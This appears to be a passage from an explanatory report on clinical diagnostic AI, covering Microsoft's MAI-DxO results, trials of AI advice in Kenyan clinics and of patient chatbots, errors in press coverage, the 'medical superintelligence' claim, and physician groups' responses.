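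Even so, clinical officers in the later trial often did not take the advice. The researchers' experts examined 1,000 red alerts:

| Experts' finding | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it in part | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
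| Officer's decision about the advice was not justified | 716 |

The main problem in this trial was neglect of good advice, not automation bias. In the earlier formula, *r* was low, so the trial is better evidence of how AI Consult performed as people used it than of how good its advice was. Clinical officers may have had practical reasons not to follow the advice, such as a patient who could not afford another test, but the experts still considered most of these decisions unjustified.

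The trial found no sign that the AI harmed anyone, although it was too small to detect rare harms. The AI cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. A clinic might reasonably adopt such a cheap tool to improve its records, even without proof that patients recover more often.

MAI-DxO might help more than these results suggest, because GPT-4o is much weaker than the models Microsoft now uses, and because Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement. But most of the patients had infections or other common complaints, which give a system that excels at rare diseases few chances to help. A trial among patients whom several doctors had failed to diagnose would be a better test of MAI-DxO, and would need fewer participants if a larger share of them stood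 to benefit.

AI has had measurable effects on narrower tasks in hospitals. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that helps nurses decide which emergency patients are most urgent. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Triage is simpler than diagnosis because the nurse only has to choose a level of urgency.

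### How many doctors already use AI?

American clinicians have adopted AI without waiting for trials of patient outcomes. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published on 15 October 2026, describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. The study covered 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States.

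The service had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries. Just over half were about clinical decisions, especially treatment and management. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9%, or about 38 million queries.

Clinicians often asked AI about areas outside their own specialty, where they have the most to gain from it but are least able to notice its mistakes. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, said there is still little information on how AI affects patients, and the study did not examine this.

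The figures cover one service, so they leave out clinicians who use only ChatGPT or another chatbot. They also count everyone who used the service during the month, whether for one question or several hundred. Still, given these figures, the doctors in Microsoft's study, who worked without reference materials, look increasingly unusual. Without MAI-DxO, many American doctors would now realistically use another AI tool.

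### Patients who ask a chatbot themselves

Patients can also consult a chatbot without a doctor. Researchers led by a team at the University of Oxford tested how well this works in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having it. They had to name a condition that could explain it and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

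The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. They also gave the same descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a language model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

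People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The models had enough medical knowledge, but much of it went unused in the conversations. Users often left out important details, and the models did not always prompt for them. When a model's answer included the right condition among several, the user did not necessarily choose it.

The models were fairly old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones might ask better questions. Participants were also acting out a problem they did not have, so when a chatbot asked how the headache felt, they could not check. Real patients would know more about their symptoms but would also be more frightened.

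The Oxford team repeated the conversations with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than the people, and their results poorly predicted how people would do. SDBench's Gatekeeper is also a simulated patient, so a system that does well with it may do much worse with real patients.

Google trained a conversational version of AMIE to lead such a consultation itself. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with 20 primary care doctors in 149 scenarios. Actors played the patients and chatted by text, without knowing whether a doctor or the AI was replying. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist physicians rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors on 24 of 26.

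In 2025, Google tested a version that could also interpret images during the conversation. According to *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), this version was also more accurate than primary care doctors, again with actors as patients.

These results suggest that an AI system trained to take a medical history can draw out information that a general chatbot would miss. But an actor works from a script that contains the relevant facts, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors rarely work by text chat. Neither study shows how AMIE would do with a patient who is in pain or whose symptoms don't fit a script.

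### The planned hospital study of MAI-DxO

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose emergency records Brodeur and colleagues used to test o1. According to EconoTimes, the patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study is prospective, meaning researchers enrol patients first and record results as they happen, instead of working from old cases.

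EconoTimes reported on 24 October 2026 that Microsoft had not given a start date for the study. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French report from the same day, also describes the study as planned. Neither report specifies the number of patients, the kinds of illness or how researchers will establish the correct diagnosis.

The study would replace the Gatekeeper with people who may forget things or contradict themselves. If the researchers include patients with minor illnesses, they could also measure how often the system raises false alarms.

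A study's results depend heavily on how the researchers decide which diagnoses are correct, because a system can disagree with physicians and be right. If physicians diagnose 85 of 100 patients correctly and the system diagnoses 95 correctly, they must disagree about at least ten patients. A study that treated the physicians' diagnoses as correct would count those disagreements as errors by the system. Having independent physicians review both diagnoses later would avoid this.

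It may also be hard to test the system's choice of investigations. If MAI-DxO recommends a biopsy that the hospital's doctors consider unnecessary, the patient will presumably not have one. Nobody will know what it would have found, and the system will have to make its diagnosis without the result. For the same reason, the study could estimate what the system's tests would have cost, but not whether they would have saved the hospital money.

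As reported, the study compares the system with physicians, rather than physicians who use the system with physicians who don't. It could therefore show that MAI-DxO is accurate with real patients, but not that doctors would take its advice or that patients would recover sooner. In Kenya, patients' outcomes did not clearly improve, although the AI advice was usually sound.

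## How accurately has the result been reported?

News reports generally gave the 2025 percentages correctly, but several credited the most accurate version of MAI-DxO with the cost savings of a cheaper version, and some headlines claimed more than the study had tested. An article written now should lead with the 2026 comparison that best reflects how doctors work. In that comparison, the system solved 83% of the NEJM cases, and generalists with textbooks and the internet solved 36%.

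### Old figures in new articles

On 29 June 2026, Space Daily presented the 2025 figures as results from a new benchmark. Its headline said that the doctors had worked "under benchmark conditions", but readers could not tell from this phrase that the doctors had no books, colleagues or search engine.

Other outlets reused the figures more carefully. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* dated Microsoft's claim to "last summer". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, compared the system with "unaided physicians" on "complex published case studies" and explained that the doctors lacked their usual tools. But it called MAI-DxO a multi-agent system, although a single model plays all five doctors.

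The date matters because each score was measured with a particular base model. The 85.5% was measured with o3, and OpenAI had released newer models by June 2026. Without a date, readers may mistake an old result for news or assume it describes what current systems can do.

### Errors in the details

The most consequential error was to combine the accuracy of one version of the system with the cost of another. *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* (Ticong, 2025) put "85.5% Accuracy, 20% Cheaper Than Doctors" in its headline, and EMARKETER's *Microsoft AI tops human physicians in diagnostic accuracy* also paired 85% accuracy with a 20% cut in costs. No version of the system achieved both. The version that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much as the doctors, and the one that cost about a fifth less than the doctors scored 79.9%.

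Microsoft's announcement made it easy to wrongly pair the 85.5% score with the cost saving, because King and Nori claimed both higher accuracy and lower cost without giving the cheaper version's score in their text. *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, correctly reported the saving with the cheaper version's score, 80%.

"Real-world" was another misleading term that came from the company. King and Nori described the cases as "real-world case records", and Galvin (2025) in Euronews called them "real-world case studies from 304 patients". The patients and their diseases were real, but the system questioned the Gatekeeper rather than the patients. Fox News avoided the problem in 2026 by using "simulated" in its headline.

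EMARKETER also called the 21 doctors a panel, which implies that they conferred. Each worked alone, and the only panel in the study was an imaginary one simulated by the AI system. Becker's Hospital Review wrote that the tool brings together several companies' models. Microsoft tried the system with different models, but the 85.5% result used only o3.

Fortune (2025) reported that MAI-DxO "is trained using" the United States Medical Licensing Examination. But Microsoft did not train a model for the system, and King and Nori mentioned the exam only as an older benchmark they wanted to improve on. Fortune's readers might conclude that training on medical questions produced the result, when most of it came from a general-purpose model.

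Fortune also repeated an error about the doctors' experience. King and Nori wrote that each doctor had 5 to 20 years in practice. According to the preprint, the middle half had between 6 and 24 years, so about a quarter, or at least five, had 24 years or more. The error made the doctors seem less experienced than they were, which made Microsoft's result look slightly less impressive.

Headlines tended to be broader than the articles beneath them. *Microsoft’s AI Is Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Disease* (Park, 2025) specified difficult cases in its summary but not in its headline. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms physicians on complex diagnostic challenges* (Shryock, 2025) included the complexity in its headline and noted just below it, before giving any numbers, the doctors' main handicap, which was that they had "limited resources".

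### Twice as accurate, or four times?

Reports of the *Science* paper gave different ratios because reporters chose different doctors to compare the system with. Reuters and Revell wrote that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) has the larger ratio in its title. The table also shows two other ways to express each comparison.

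| Comparison | Correct diagnoses | Ratio of correct diagnoses | Gap | Ratio of missed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, doctors without references | 83% and 22% | 3.8 | 61 points | 4.6 |
| NEJM cases, doctors with references | 83% and 36% | 2.3 | 47 points | 3.8 |
| Emergency cases | 80% and 47% | 1.7 | 33 points | 2.7 |

"Up to four times" rounds up from 3.8 and describes only the comparison least favourable to doctors. 박 gives the ratios separately in the text of the iNews24 report, but the subheading applies the largest one to both rare diseases and emergencies, when the correct ratio for emergencies is 1.7.

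Ratios of correct diagnoses are a poor choice for a headline when one score is low. Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points and reduced the ratio from 3.8 to 2.3, although the system had not changed. If the doctors had solved 5% of the cases, the ratio would have been almost 17, and the system would still have missed 17 cases in 100. Giving both percentages avoids this problem.

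We think the best headline comparison is 83% and 36%. It comes from the peer-reviewed paper, and doctors who can look things up are closer to normal practice than doctors who can't. A careful report could put it like this:

> In a simulation based on difficult published cases, Microsoft's AI system made the correct diagnosis 83% of the time. Generalist doctors, working alone with textbooks and the internet, did so 36% of the time.

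The emergency results belong in the next sentence, because they show a smaller lead on more typical cases. They are less suitable for the headline because it is unclear how Microsoft chose the cases or whether the doctors could use references for them. The figures 85.5% and 20% are correct for the 2025 preprint and should appear with that date.

Press accounts also differ on whether the hospital study in Boston has begun. 박 writes that Microsoft has started it, but EconoTimes described it as planned a day later. "Planned" is the safer word until Microsoft announces that it has enrolled patients.

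### "Medical superintelligence"

Microsoft put the phrase "medical superintelligence" in the titles of both its announcements, in 2025 and 2026. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Wired, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the first result "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence". According to 박, Suleyman described the second result as an important step towards the same goal.

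Galvin explains superintelligence as AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities in every way. King and Nori used the word only in their title and did not define it. They came closest when they wrote that AI can combine breadth and depth, and that its clinical reasoning exceeds that of "any individual physician" in many respects. The study does not support such a broad claim, because it tested 21 generalists and no specialists.

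In the same announcement, they acknowledged that the cases were unusual and that the doctors were not allowed outside help. They also said that wider use would require evidence from real clinical settings, as well as governance and regulation, and that doctors' work is "much broader than simply making a diagnosis".

King also told Fortune that doctors "aren't going anywhere". The text of the announcement was much more cautious than its title, but many more people see a title than read a list of limitations.

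There is a reasonable case for the strong wording. By writing "path" and "step", Microsoft did not claim to have reached the goal. On the held-out cases, MAI-DxO was about twice as accurate as the best doctor in the study, and the cases came from every branch of medicine. People call chess programs superhuman even though they can only play chess. By that standard, a system could be superhuman at diagnosis without being able to comfort a patient or set a broken bone. Playing down the result could also do harm if it discouraged someone with an undiagnosed illness from seeking a useful second opinion.

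Chess programs earned their reputation by beating world champions, but MAI-DxO has not been tested against the medical equivalent. SDBench could not provide that test, because its answer key consists largely of hospital doctors' own diagnoses.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the phrase. King and Nori wrote that people already used its consumer products, such as Bing and Copilot, for more than 50 million health-related sessions a day, and that the company had set up a consumer health team in late 2024. They ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. In *Our values in operation*, Microsoft AI writes that it expects the medical model it is building with the Mayo Clinic to improve Copilot Health. 박 adds that Microsoft is bringing its scattered health research teams together under Suleyman's division to speed up development.

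Microsoft's interest in the result is a reason to be careful where the company's language goes further than its data, but not to doubt the measured scores, which have been peer reviewed. "Medical superintelligence" is the name of a goal, and journalists who use the term should attribute it to Microsoft. The result supports the narrower claim that the system is better than individual generalists at diagnosing difficult cases in a simulation.

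### The physician groups' statement

Three weeks before the *Science* paper appeared, six American doctors' organisations publicly objected to similar language from other people. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) dates their joint statement to 30 September 2026, while the American College of Physicians' copy, *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 October. The American Medical Association (AMA) signed it with the national organisations for family physicians, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists, and surgeons.

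The groups objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than physicians, or that physicians can't be trusted to make decisions without consulting it. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They added that AI has tremendous potential, but that patient safety and physicians' expertise must guide its development.

They named no one, but the timing suggests they meant the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. At a summit in Washington the day before, Kennedy had said that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Kennedy also said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Another OpenAI executive, Felipe Millon, made a similar claim at the event, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor.

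Kennedy argued that a doctor with six minutes for a visit can't read a thousand-page medical record, but that AI can. The campaign group Defend Public Health replied in *Whopper of the Week* (2026) that information is only one part of care and that patients want to be treated by people who know them.

Microsoft's study offers little support for Kennedy's argument. The doctors it tested were generalists, so their results cannot be extended to "any doctor in the country". MAI-DxO also did not have to read a long record, and in the intensive care study, complete records did not make the four models more accurate.

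The groups' statement is mainly about trust and responsibility, and the signatories have a professional interest in keeping doctors in charge, so it does not settle the question of accuracy either. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) had reported in August on a framework in which the AMA also insists on a central role for doctors.

Some experts think this role could make care worse. Littrell cites a September paper in the medical journal JAMA in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla concluded that AI alone is likely to be better at medicine's cognitive tasks than doctors, with or without AI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an August JAMA article, raises the same possibility, because clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model. Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark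 physician backlash as debate over medical AI*, reports the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that some of the studies Emanuel and Khosla had reviewed were simulations. The objection is fair because in the trials where GPT-4 alone did better than doctors who used it, someone had already collected the relevant facts. In the Oxford study, members of the public had to supply the facts themselves, and the chatbots' advantage disappeared.

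The case for using AI as a second opinion is stronger than the case for using it alone. AI can be useful to a doctor without being the better diagnostician, as long as it catches some of the doctor's mistakes and the doctor can recognise good advice. The physician groups did not oppose this use, and many of their members have adopted AI. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, published in 2026, 81% used AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023.

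Fear of lawsuits may still stop doctors from acting on AI recommendations. Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said that a doctor who follows AI against the usual standard of care is liable if the patient does badly. If the patient does well, no one sues, but the doctor gains no legal protection for the next case.

Suppose AI recommends departing from standard care for 100 patients, and that this would help 70 of them and harm 30 to the same degree. A doctor who followed every recommendation would do more good than harm but could face 30 lawsuits, while one who ignored them all would meet the standard of care every time, even though 70 patients would miss a benefit. Anderson expects AI to become part of that standard eventually, but at different speeds in different places.
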